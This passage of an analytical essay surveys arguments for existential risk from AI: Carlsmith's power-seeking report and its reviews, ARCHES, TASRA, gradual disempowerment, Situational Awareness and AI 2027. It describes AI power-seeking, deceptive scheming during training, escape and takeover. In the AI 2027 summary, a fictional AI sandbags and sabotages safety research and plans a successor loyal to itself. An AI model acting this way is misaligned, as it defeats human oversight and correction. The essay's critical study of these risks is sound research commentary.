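The total is the product of the premises' probabilities, so it changes in proportion to each one. Someone who now regards the timelines premise as settled would get 7.9 percent instead of 5.1. Doubling the alignment difficulty figure to 80 percent would double the total to 10.3 percent, while lowering that figure to 15 percent would reduce the total to 1.9 percent. Raising the first five figures to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent would also double the total, although no figure would rise by more than 12 percentage points.

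Carlsmith tried low and high values for all six premises and got overall probabilities from about 0.1 to 40 percent. He admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit all the premises, such as a developer building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

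In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He gave no reasons in the note and left the six original figures in place, so readers can't tell which premise he now thought more likely.

### Conditional probabilities and the number of steps

To find the probability that several things will all happen, one multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

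P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

Multiplying the premises' individual probabilities would give too low an answer if the premises tend to be true together. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out careful or careless about AI, and two failures each have a 20 percent chance in a careful world and an 80 percent chance in a careless one. Each failure has a 50 percent chance overall, so multiplying gives a 25 percent chance of both. But if the first failure happens, the world is probably careless, so the second then has a 68 percent chance, and the true probability of both is 34 percent. With five such failures, multiplying would give 3 percent, but the correct answer would be 16 percent.

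Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, but people may find it hard to imagine that five unlikely things have already happened and adjust their estimates fully. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100 percent, so each extra step lowers the total. Critics call this the "multiple stage fallacy". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, raised it in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and called 5 percent "much too low". He used three premises, giving 85 percent to timelines and 95 percent to each of the others, and reached a total of more than 77 percent.

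Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and replied that some outcomes do require many things to happen, which an argument with few steps can hide. He also restated the argument with only three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He acknowledged that this was a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

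Soares also objected that the structure of Carlsmith's argument makes survival look too easy, because humanity is safe if any one of the six premises is false. Soares thought it more natural to ask how many things must go right for humanity to survive. If there were six, each with a 90 percent chance given the others, the chance of survival would be only 53 percent. Carlsmith restated his premises in positive terms, but this didn't address Soares's point, because any one of the positive statements was still enough for safety.

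The reviews offer some evidence that the number of steps affects the final estimate. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, was surprised that his six figures multiplied to 0.4 percent, since he would have guessed closer to 2 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. Multiplying gave both reviewers a lower answer than their direct judgment, though this doesn't show which is more accurate.

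### The reviewers and their estimates

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reviewers included Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later helped write *AI 2027*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*. The philosophers Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad, Ben Levinstein and David Wallace also wrote reviews, as did the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda. Two reviewers remained anonymous, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who studies AI wrote another review but declined to make it public in this form.

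In 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked nearly the same questions of 21 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. The table below gives their median answers and those of the nine reviewers who gave a probability for each of the six premises in the table above.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
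|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
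| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Wallace put the overall risk at 2 percent. The anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001 percent but may have misread one of the questions. The median of the twelve reviews is about 3 percent, a little below Carlsmith's figure, but the estimates vary so widely that the median is weak evidence of the true risk. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had commented on an early draft, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 percent from the same premises and would now say 4 percent. He considered the difference from Carlsmith tiny compared with everyone's uncertainty.

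People reached similar totals for different reasons. Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith exactly on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but his total was a tenth as large. He expected slower progress in AI, thought people would be better at regaining control, and doubted that losing it would necessarily be a catastrophe. His 25 percent estimate for timelines is surprising in hindsight, since *Situational Awareness* forecasts very rapid progress.

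The superforecasters thought dangerous AI more likely than Carlsmith did, but thought people much more likely to contain it. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* quotes an extra question from their questionnaire about the multiple stage fallacy. The question asked whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would otherwise have given. Their six medians multiply to 0.2 percent, well below their overall figure of 1 percent. The product of the medians doesn't have to equal the overall figure, but the gap is in the direction Soares would expect.

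Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. He did not find their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future, where they had less of a track record. He also said he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### Would a useful AI seek power?

Garfinkel found the report clear and balanced but was least convinced by instrumental convergence. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he describes an AI trained with human feedback. Its trainers penalise anything close to violence in many situations. They also penalise walking through a fire exit, but the training building has only one. In a new building, the AI uses the fire exits but remains peaceful. It is misaligned without seeking power, and Garfinkel saw no reason to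 think such cases would be rare.

Carlsmith conceded that the example was useful and that he should say more about it. He suggested that the hypothesis fits goals about outcomes, such as making as much money as possible, better than rules about conduct, such as staying out of fire exits. This concession is significant because his definition of a misaligned system covers both.

Garfinkel's second example is a toy car that can turn on its engine or leave it off. Turning it on opens up many routes, so almost any goal for the car would favour doing so. But if people want the engine off, a little negative feedback will train the car to leave it off. Giving the car more speeds would multiply its options without making this training any harder. Instrumental convergence means that most possible goals favour power, but training doesn't select goals at random.

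Garfinkel also doubted that training could accidentally turn a harmless assistant into a system that seizes power. If the system learned by trial and error, its first attempts to take power would be clumsy, and people would notice and punish them. He was more worried about a system that tested its plans in an internal simulation that nobody could inspect. Carlsmith replied that he feared people would reward good behaviour by a system that was behaving well only to get power later, and so strengthen the scheming behind it. He did not expect them to reward visibly bad behaviour.

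This reply depends on how often training produces such systems. In the report, Carlsmith describes active deception as a fairly specific behaviour and says he is unsure how common it will be. He told Aschenbrenner that it would not be exotic to expect deception from a system that already sought power and cared about the long term. The two statements are compatible, but they don't settle whether ordinary training would produce such systems, which Garfinkel doubted.

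Garfinkel's other example was a human couch potato, who makes plans and understands power but mostly stays at home playing video games. Carlsmith answered that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He said the real question was whether developers could build a couch potato that was also far better than any human at science, hacking and strategy, because such a system could gain power with very little effort. But he granted that many excellent scientists have no great appetite for power, so scientific ability doesn't have to come with a desire for it.

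Carlsmith called the possibility of training AIs to dislike power-seeking one of his main sources of optimism. He saw two obstacles. Developers may fail to describe every bad form of power-seeking, so an AI trained never to kill might freeze people instead. They also can't train an AI to avoid power altogether, since a useful AI has to keep itself running and learn new things.

### Could competition keep AI in check?

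Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that people already live with powerful agents whose goals conflict with theirs. His examples were Amazon and China, which has a huge army and the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. Other countries, companies and laws keep such agents in check, and he expected the same with AI. A misaligned system would appear in a world full of other AIs, many of them helping people defend their computers or fight back. If it caused havoc, the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips to it.

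Carlsmith replied that rivalry among AIs would not necessarily help people. Humans compete fiercely and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no power over their future. He imagined a world run by many AIs, each trying to get more clicks for a different website. They might keep one another in check while people lost control of everything. Competition would protect people only if they and the AIs they control could keep up with the other AIs.

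Carlsmith also disagreed that it would take a coincidence for many AIs to fail in the same way. He argued that if nobody has worked out how to make APS systems safe, everyone who builds one will build an unsafe one. Aschenbrenner thought it would be easy to tell one AI to fight another. Carlsmith answered that an army relying on a misaligned AI would have to give it more resources and freedom in order to win, and that controlling it would be almost as hard as aligning it.

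Carlsmith's reply shows that having many AIs does not guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that people would fall behind. That depends on whether planning and strategic awareness give AIs a decisive advantage over the simpler tools that people could safely use. He found such an advantage highly plausible and agreed that the assumption should be explicit in the argument. If the assumption is wrong, both the incentives premise and the disempowerment premise become less likely.

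### Later criticism from philosophers

In his review, Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1 percent and asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. Carlsmith had cited theorems by the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues as a formal version of his reasoning. Three years after his review, Thorstad examined theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and concluded that they do not strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe.

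*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses Thorstad's paper alongside one by another philosopher, Gallow, who accepts that some goals are useful to almost any agent but doubts that power is among them. It takes the two papers to show a lack of support for the hypothesis that AIs will seek power, which is weaker than showing that they won't. Nobody had yet found a satisfactory general way to state the claim mathematically, let alone prove it.

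*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also points out that instrumental convergence alone is not enough to predict a catastrophe. Before releasing a system, developers must find it hard to remove its tendency to seek power, and the resulting struggle for power must be able to cause catastrophic harm. Carlsmith's premises cover both points. But his 40 percent estimate for alignment difficulty already assumes some tendency towards power-seeking, so doubts about instrumental convergence should lower it.

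Other critics noted that the report contains little about how an AI would weigh the risks of seizing power against the benefits. An AI that could be caught and shut down, or that could get most of what it wanted by cooperating, might decide a takeover wasn't worth attempting. Carlsmith later admitted that his report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting such trade-offs and said he had tried to do better in a subsequent report on scheming.

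Some writers have kept the structure of the argument but dropped its date. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) requires only that the relevant systems arrive in the "not-too-distant future". It also splits Carlsmith's definition of an APS system into capability, goal-directedness and awareness, so that readers can look for evidence of each.

### How the reviews compare with peer review

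Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, chose the reviewers and collected their answers, so the review was less independent than a journal's, where the editor normally has no stake in the paper. At least two reviewers, Garfinkel and Soares, had already commented on earlier drafts, and Garfinkel said he would have changed his mind more if he hadn't already known many of the arguments. The foundation was also a major funder of AI safety research, which might have made some people reluctant to criticise it. But seven of the twelve reviewers gave lower estimates than Carlsmith, and Thorstad's was about 250,000 times smaller. One reader was surprised to find so few mainstream machine learning researchers on the list. Such researchers might have said more about whether the report's picture of training was realistic.

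Reviewers knew whose work they were reading, and ten of the twelve signed their reviews. At most journals and conferences, readers never learn who the reviewers were. Signed reviews let readers consider a reviewer's expertise and known opinions. Signing may also make reviewers more polite, though they could send Open Philanthropy private comments that it would not pass on to Carlsmith.

The procedure was much more open than most peer review. Anyone can read the objections and replies side by side, including Carlsmith's concessions. The questionnaire also asked for a probability for each premise, which conference reviewers don't normally provide, so readers can see which premises two people disagree on. But publication depended on the reviewers' consent, and the economist's objections remain unknown.

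Reviewers could not reject the report, because Carlsmith had already made it public in April 2021. Aschenbrenner's review is dated that August. The foundation told reviewers that their answers would help improve the next version, but Carlsmith did not have to satisfy them. The version he posted to arXiv in June 2022 still had the six original figures and the wording of instrumental convergence that Garfinkel had criticised. A referee could have insisted that he address the fire-exit example before publication. Readers who skip the reviews will miss one of the best objections to the report and Carlsmith's partial agreement with it.

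### From report to book chapter

Carlsmith revised the arXiv version in August 2024. He also prepared a version less than half as long, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", for *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), which brought together supporters and critics of the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. One of the book's three editors had reviewed Carlsmith's report and given its argument the lowest probability of any reviewer.

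Oxford University Press publishes the book. University presses normally ask outside scholars to assess a book, but these scholars may see only a proposal or a few chapters, and the catalogue entry doesn't describe any review. So it is unclear whether referees checked Carlsmith's chapter in detail.

In the conclusion of the shorter version, Carlsmith puts the risk above 10 percent, in line with his 2022 note, and says powerful AI agents will more likely than not become feasible within his lifetime. Any review the chapter received does not cover the longer report, which the British government has cited. That report remains unreviewed in the sense used here, although it has received more published criticism than many journal papers.

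## Two surveys of how AI could harm whole societies: ARCHES (2020) and TASRA (2023)

Carlsmith's report is mainly about AI systems that seek power, but in his exchange with Aschenbrenner he also imagined rival AIs keeping one another in check while people lost control of everything. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, co-wrote two surveys that discuss this possibility much more. Both cover disasters for which no single AI system, company or person is to blame.

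Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* for AI researchers who already have some interest in preventing human extinction. They examine 29 directions for technical research and ask how each might reduce or increase the risk, but they don't try to show that extinction is likely.

### Prepotent AI

An AI system is "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if people could not stop or reverse the change even if everyone agreed to. Critch and Krueger suggest three abilities that might make a system prepotent. It might do better science and engineering than all the world's experts together. It might copy itself and use up resources faster than people could respond, as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal. Or it might persuade whole nations to hand over what they own.

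On his web page for *ARCHES*, Critch describes prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI. A prepotent AI may need less intelligence, but it must have a much larger effect. A machine that copies itself quickly might be prepotent without being very intelligent, whereas a human-level AI would not be prepotent if people could switch it off.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its deployment. This differs from the usual meaning, since a system that killed everyone would count even if its developers had wanted it to. They chose survival as the test because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree about what it would mean for AI to serve all of humanity. The definition therefore leaves out a permanent dictatorship, although many writers would count one as an existential catastrophe.

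Critch and Krueger fear prepotent AI mainly because people are fragile. Humans need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would therefore kill us, just as most planets would. Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent AI would probably kill us too if nobody had made an effort to keep it safe.

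But developers don't choose designs at random, as Garfinkel pointed out about Carlsmith's argument. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how hard developers try, and leave open how much effort would be enough. Critch's research centre, CHAI, made a stronger claim in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety”* (2020), which described the threat from prepotence as "arguably inevitable".

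### Five routes to deployment

How could anyone come to deploy an AI that humanity could not survive? Critch and Krueger ask a series of yes-or-no questions about its developers, which lead to five routes:

1. No single team was mainly responsible. For example, one group's system might gain a missing ability from an algorithm that another group had published.
2. One team was responsible but did not realise that the system was or would become prepotent.
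3. The team knew that the system would be prepotent but wrongly believed that people would survive.
4. The team knew the danger, but the system got out through an accident, a theft or its own efforts.
5. The team released the system anyway, out of malice or indifference, or because someone had talked them into it.

The routes call for different precautions. Better security might prevent a theft, but it wouldn't help a team that misunderstood its own system. The uncoordinated route is the hardest to guard against because each group may have acted sensibly on its own. Critch and Krueger compare it to pollution, which many countries produce for their own economic reasons.

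ARCHES also describes four social conditions that would make these mistakes more likely: races between developers, an economy that no longer needs people, the loss of human skills, and poor public discussion of the risks. Discussion could suffer if researchers raised too many false alarms or if opinions about AI came to follow party lines. Critch and Krueger don't claim that this second list is complete.

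### Why an obedient AI is not enough

Much safety research is about making one AI system do what one person wants. Critch and Krueger consider this necessary, but they expect that soon after anyone succeeds, many people will be giving instructions to many systems. Outsiders will want a share in controlling a powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and competitors will imitate it.

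Each system might then obey its own user and still contribute to a disaster. The 2010 Flash Crash, for example, could happen without any trading program disobeying its owner. Switching systems off also becomes more complicated. Shutting down thousands of AI systems at once could be dangerous even if shutting down one is not, just as a hospital can manage if one doctor takes a sick day but not if all of them do.

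This is why Critch and Krueger separate existential safety from obedience. They think success with single systems could even increase the danger. Developers who trusted their system might release it sooner, and methods that worked on weak systems might give false confidence about strong ones. Research on single systems should help researchers understand groups of them, but companies could sell the resulting products before anyone had studied those groups.

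A more optimistic view is that people will solve these problems through treaties and institutions. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to stop producing CFCs, 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger cite the First World War as a counterexample, because military leaders had machine guns and mustard gas but no tactics suited to them. They don't decide which case is the better guide, and argue only that researchers should prepare in advance. The ozone treaty is probably too encouraging a precedent, because no country expected to dominate the others by producing more CFCs.

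Critch later took a firmer position in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. He said that existential risk was most likely to come from competition among many AIs and their owners, and that companies would have little commercial reason to prevent harms to everyone else.

### Judging research by its effect on survival

For each of the 29 research directions, Critch and Krueger give an analogy from human life, summarize existing research, and describe how the work could help prevent extinction and how it could backfire. Tools that show how an AI reached its decisions, for instance, might let developers discover that it was dangerous before releasing it. But the same tools could help engineers build far more complicated systems, perhaps too complicated for the tools to explain. Training an AI to give convincing explanations might also teach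 it to deceive people when it was wrong.

Some of the research directions conflict. A committee overseeing a powerful AI should be able to talk in private, because a member who suspected a fault might be afraid to propose a shutdown if the AI could find out. But an AI may need to predict how a committee's members would reach a decision in order to serve them well. Critch and Krueger recommend research on both problems and admit that the aims are directly opposed.

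This method makes researchers think about harm, which computer scientists had rarely done in their papers. But it has no scale for comparing benefits with side effects, and Critch and Krueger do not rank the directions, so it gives little help to a funder who can support only one project. Researchers could also justify almost any project by inventing a suitable story. Critch and Krueger call the method "highly rudimentary" and say that a list limited to research with no possible side effects would have been almost empty.

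### TASRA's questions and types

Three years later, Critch again used yes-or-no questions in a survey written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *TASRA*, short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" (Critch and Russell, 2023), covers harms to whole societies, including ones far less severe than extinction. It uses a method from safety engineers, who start with a failure they want to avoid and keep dividing the ways it could happen until they have covered every case.

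| Question about the AI's creators | Answer | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for the AI? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Employers and police rely on the same program for predicting arrests, and innocent people can't get work |
| If so, did they expect a major effect on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | A popular advice chatbot leads whole groups of friends to quit their jobs |
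| If so, did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant makes its users distrust one another |
| If so, did they intend to harm anyone? | No | 4. Willful indifference | A company ignores staff who warn that its product may be harming users |
| If so, were they mainly acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals adapt software for delivery drones to carry explosives |
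| | Yes | 6. State weaponization | An army uses drones for mass killing |

The story about the email assistant shows how the questions work. A company with more than a billion users releases a program that drafts replies and privately explains its suggestions. The program learns from how often people send its drafts. People send more drafts when the explanation makes them nervous, perhaps by warning that a friend might take offence, so the program learns to make them nervous. After some years, many users have become anxious and distrustful.

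The harm from the assistant is Type 3 because the company that built it did not expect a substantial risk. It is not Type 1, since a single company created the assistant, and it is not Type 2, since the company expected a feature for a billion people to have a large effect. In the story, the creators wish they had asked people how they felt about their email, instead of measuring only how much people used the product.

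If employees had instead warned the managers, who carried on because the product was profitable, the harm to users would be the same, but it would be Type 4. Better measurement would not be enough, because the company already had the information. For cases like this, *TASRA* recommends industry standards and outside audits, along with AI systems that auditors can understand.

### Does the list cover every case?

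A series of yes-or-no questions will classify every case if each question has a clear answer. But Critch and Russell don't say how large an effect must be to count as "major" or when a group counts as "unified", so two people could classify the same event differently. They describe Type 1 as a hedge against gaps in the other five types, which depend on the creators' intentions. If many groups built different parts for different purposes, there may be no single intention to ask about.

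The drone example exposes a more serious problem with the tree. Its questions concern the AI's creators, and the drone company only wanted to deliver parcels, so the attack should fall under Type 2 or 3. Critch and Russell list an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2, but they discuss the drones under Type 5. The criminals could count as creators of the modified software, but a terrorist who asked an ordinary chatbot for help would not have created anything. This kind of misuse has no obvious place in the tree, though Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give it its own category in their overview.

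It can also be hard to find out what creators expected. *The AI risk repository* sorts 1,725 published descriptions of risks by whether a person or an AI causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, and when it occurs. Its researchers could classify only 86 percent of the descriptions, and 136 did not contain enough information. Answering TASRA's questions requires even more information, since the answers depend on what the creators believed.

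Even sorting every societal-scale harm perfectly into one of the six types would not show which types are likely. If a harm occurs, the chances of the six types must add up to 100 percent, whether Type 1 has a 95 percent chance or a 1 percent chance. The only advantage over overlapping categories is that nobody would count the same disaster twice.

Critch and Russell similarly use a deliberately silly example to show that a classification can cover every disaster without helping to prevent any. One could sort disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, and even estimate the probabilities, since about a third of days qualify. They therefore ask readers to judge their own classification by whether it reveals new risks or useful remedies.

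### When many firms hand decisions to AI

TASRA tells the story of a "production web". Competing companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Other programs and robots then replace most workers. Goods become cheaper and living standards rise, while firms that insist on employing people fall behind.

Automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can complete deals faster that way. Eventually they can supply everything they need without humans. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them from using up farmland, water and oxygen.

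This story falls under Type 1 at the tree's first question, because no single group created the web. The usual safeguards could miss this kind of harm, since a regulator who inspected the companies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Critch and Russell conclude that some institution must watch how automated companies interact worldwide and check whether people could still shut them down or redirect them. They also suggest that companies report their use of computing power, as they already do with money.

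But the tree stops too early to show who could have acted differently. The researchers who published the original algorithm may not have foreseen its effects, and the firms that sold the assistants may have expected only good ones. Board members who grew worried but carried on would be closer to Type 4. All of them made choices, though none was responsible for the whole outcome.

The weakest step is the claim that the companies would escape control by their owners, customers and governments. Critch and Russell point out that oil and tobacco companies have been very hard to regulate. But those companies still need people to buy their products, so the examples show that an industry can resist control, not that it could do without people. The story also requires robots that can maintain a whole industrial economy. Critch and Krueger described a similar machine economy in 2020, with the same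 gap.

The production web would not be prepotent for much of the story, because people could still stop it if they all agreed. They don't agree in time. Critch and Krueger had briefly considered a disaster that humanity could prevent at every point but never does, and set it aside. Their definition of prepotence suits a sudden loss of control better than a slow failure like this one.

### Publication and reception

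As far as the public record shows, neither ARCHES nor TASRA has been peer reviewed. CHAI lists ARCHES as a preprint and gives only arXiv as the venue for TASRA. On his web page, Critch also calls ARCHES a preprint and warns that it is "very far from an authoritative or final statement". CHAI announced ARCHES on 30 May 2020, and the arXiv version is dated 11 June.

Informed people read ARCHES before it came out. Critch thanks 18 people for conversations of at least three hours each, including Soares, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, and the authors thank eight others for editorial feedback. But nobody published a set of critical reviews of ARCHES like the set published for Carlsmith's report.

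Much of the early response was friendly and came from people already interested in AI safety. In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, the blogger jbkjr (2020) praised Critch for distinguishing existential safety from safety in general, and delegation from alignment. The Alignment Newsletter summarised the main ideas but left out the 29 research directions for lack of space. A reader who shared *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* on the forum LessWrong was most interested in the comparison with pollution.

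Critch (2023) announced TASRA as an "arXiv draft" on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, and told readers that many of its ideas would not be new to them. He and Russell wrote the paper partly because the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio had called for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong. The British government also cited one of Critch's forum posts.

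### Gradual loss of control

By 2025, the slow version of the danger was known as gradual disempowerment, an idea Krueger had helped to develop. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their labour and thinking, even if no AI seizes power. The longer preprint, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), adds that this could happen without any single breakthrough in AI.

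In TASRA's terms, this is a Type 1 risk. The production web story is mainly about companies, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also consider governments and culture. A government could not easily rescue people from an automated economy if they were also losing influence over the government.

This later work did pass peer review. The preprint appeared in January 2025, and a shorter, 11-page version was then published in the ICML proceedings. Reviewers approved only the shorter version. Because it is a position paper, acceptance means that they found the argument worth publishing, not that they confirmed its forecast.

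In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the preprint under the heading "We Finally Have a Good Paper". He said he had been trying to make a version of its argument for some time, but he knew of no good solution. The preprint recommends more research, regulation and international coordination, much as Critch and Russell had.

Critics have since questioned how the process would work. *Why do we need social singularity*, a preprint from August 2026, examines Kulveit and colleagues' account alongside a related one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. A slow process gives people time to notice and respond, so anyone who concludes that control would be lost for good also has to explain why voters, workers and governments would keep failing to act while they still could.

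## Two self-published forecasts: "Situational Awareness" (2024) and "AI 2027" (2025)

Two other influential texts, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025), describe a much faster change than gradual disempowerment. In both, AI systems take over AI research and soon improve faster than their developers can follow. Both give dates, so readers can check the forecasts against events. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the texts on their own websites, which was quick and avoided even arXiv's light screening.

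### From trend lines to a security contest

Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021, later worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI. Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time his 165-page series came out. Such a firm may profit when others believe that AGI is near. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", and thanks friends for comments on drafts.

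The argument starts with a sum. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The listing for a talk he gave at Stanford, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), gives the rates he uses. Computing power for training grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which is a little more than tripling. Better algorithms add about 0.5 more, because a method that needs half the computing power is worth as much as twice the hardware. Together they give the growth in "effective compute":

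0.5 + 0.5 = 1 order of magnitude a year

Four years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10,000. In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), Aschenbrenner projects a thousandfold to millionfold increase (3 to 6 orders of magnitude) by 2027. He adds gains from "unhobbling", or removing practical limits on a model, for example by giving it tools, long-term memory or more time to think.

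He then translates these quantities into abilities. He writes that in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models went from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He argues that a similar jump from GPT-4 would produce a model that could do an expert's work, so he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

The conversion from effective compute to school ages is the weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument. Researchers can measure growth in computing power and efficiency, but they have no way to place a language model on a scale of school ages. GPT-4 could pass difficult exams and still fail at simple jobs that a teenager learns in a week. One earlier jump is not enough to predict whether the next will reach the level of a professional researcher. Aschenbrenner relies on unhobbling to make up any shortfall, but his calculation includes no yearly rate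 for it. He also acknowledges that developers may run short of training data and need new algorithms to compensate. Effective compute could therefore keep growing as he projects and his forecast could still be wrong.

He then argues that AIs able to do AI research would speed up their own improvement. Developers could run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress (five orders of magnitude at the rates above) in a year or less. Adding researchers would not be enough to make research at least ten times as fast, because they would still have to share the computers on which they run experiments.

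The last part of the argument is political. *Summary of Situational Awareness* explains that Aschenbrenner expects the American and Chinese governments to recognise within a few years how close superintelligence is, and to spend enormous sums to reach it first. He expects the US government to nationalise AGI research, partly to stop spies from stealing it and partly to keep private companies from becoming more powerful than governments. If he is right, much of the current work on regulating AI companies will soon be irrelevant.

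Aschenbrenner also argues that the United States must win this contest to preserve a liberal world order. He has no trend line to support this claim, which depends on choices governments have yet to make. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection to racing applies here too, since the winner could lose control of the AI it built.

### The story told in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (2025) turned similar expectations into a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record, wrote the content with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both reviewed Carlsmith's report. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the content to make it more engaging. An earlier scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2021 correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports.

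The group wrote a complete draft of "AI 2027", threw it away and started again. The forecast drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

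| Date in the story | What happens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 handles much routine coding | 1.5 |
| January and February 2027 | Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best research engineers; China steals it | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", better, faster and cheaper than the best human programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 |
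| August 2027 | The White House sees AI as an arms race and plans for attacks on Chinese data centres | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

The multiplier rises far more slowly than the workforce. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. They make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because they have to wait for experiments. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress in the story and doesn't speed up. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times as fast.

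Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks, while the company could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. It quietly sabotages some safety research and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety work, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Someone leaks their memo about this to the New York Times. A committee of company managers and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.

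The story splits at this decision. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and builds Agent-5. People then become irrelevant to AI development and eventually lose control, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #51* summarises it. The AIs later kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain slows down to build a safer system, and humans stay in charge. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, and say they would not recommend either as a plan.

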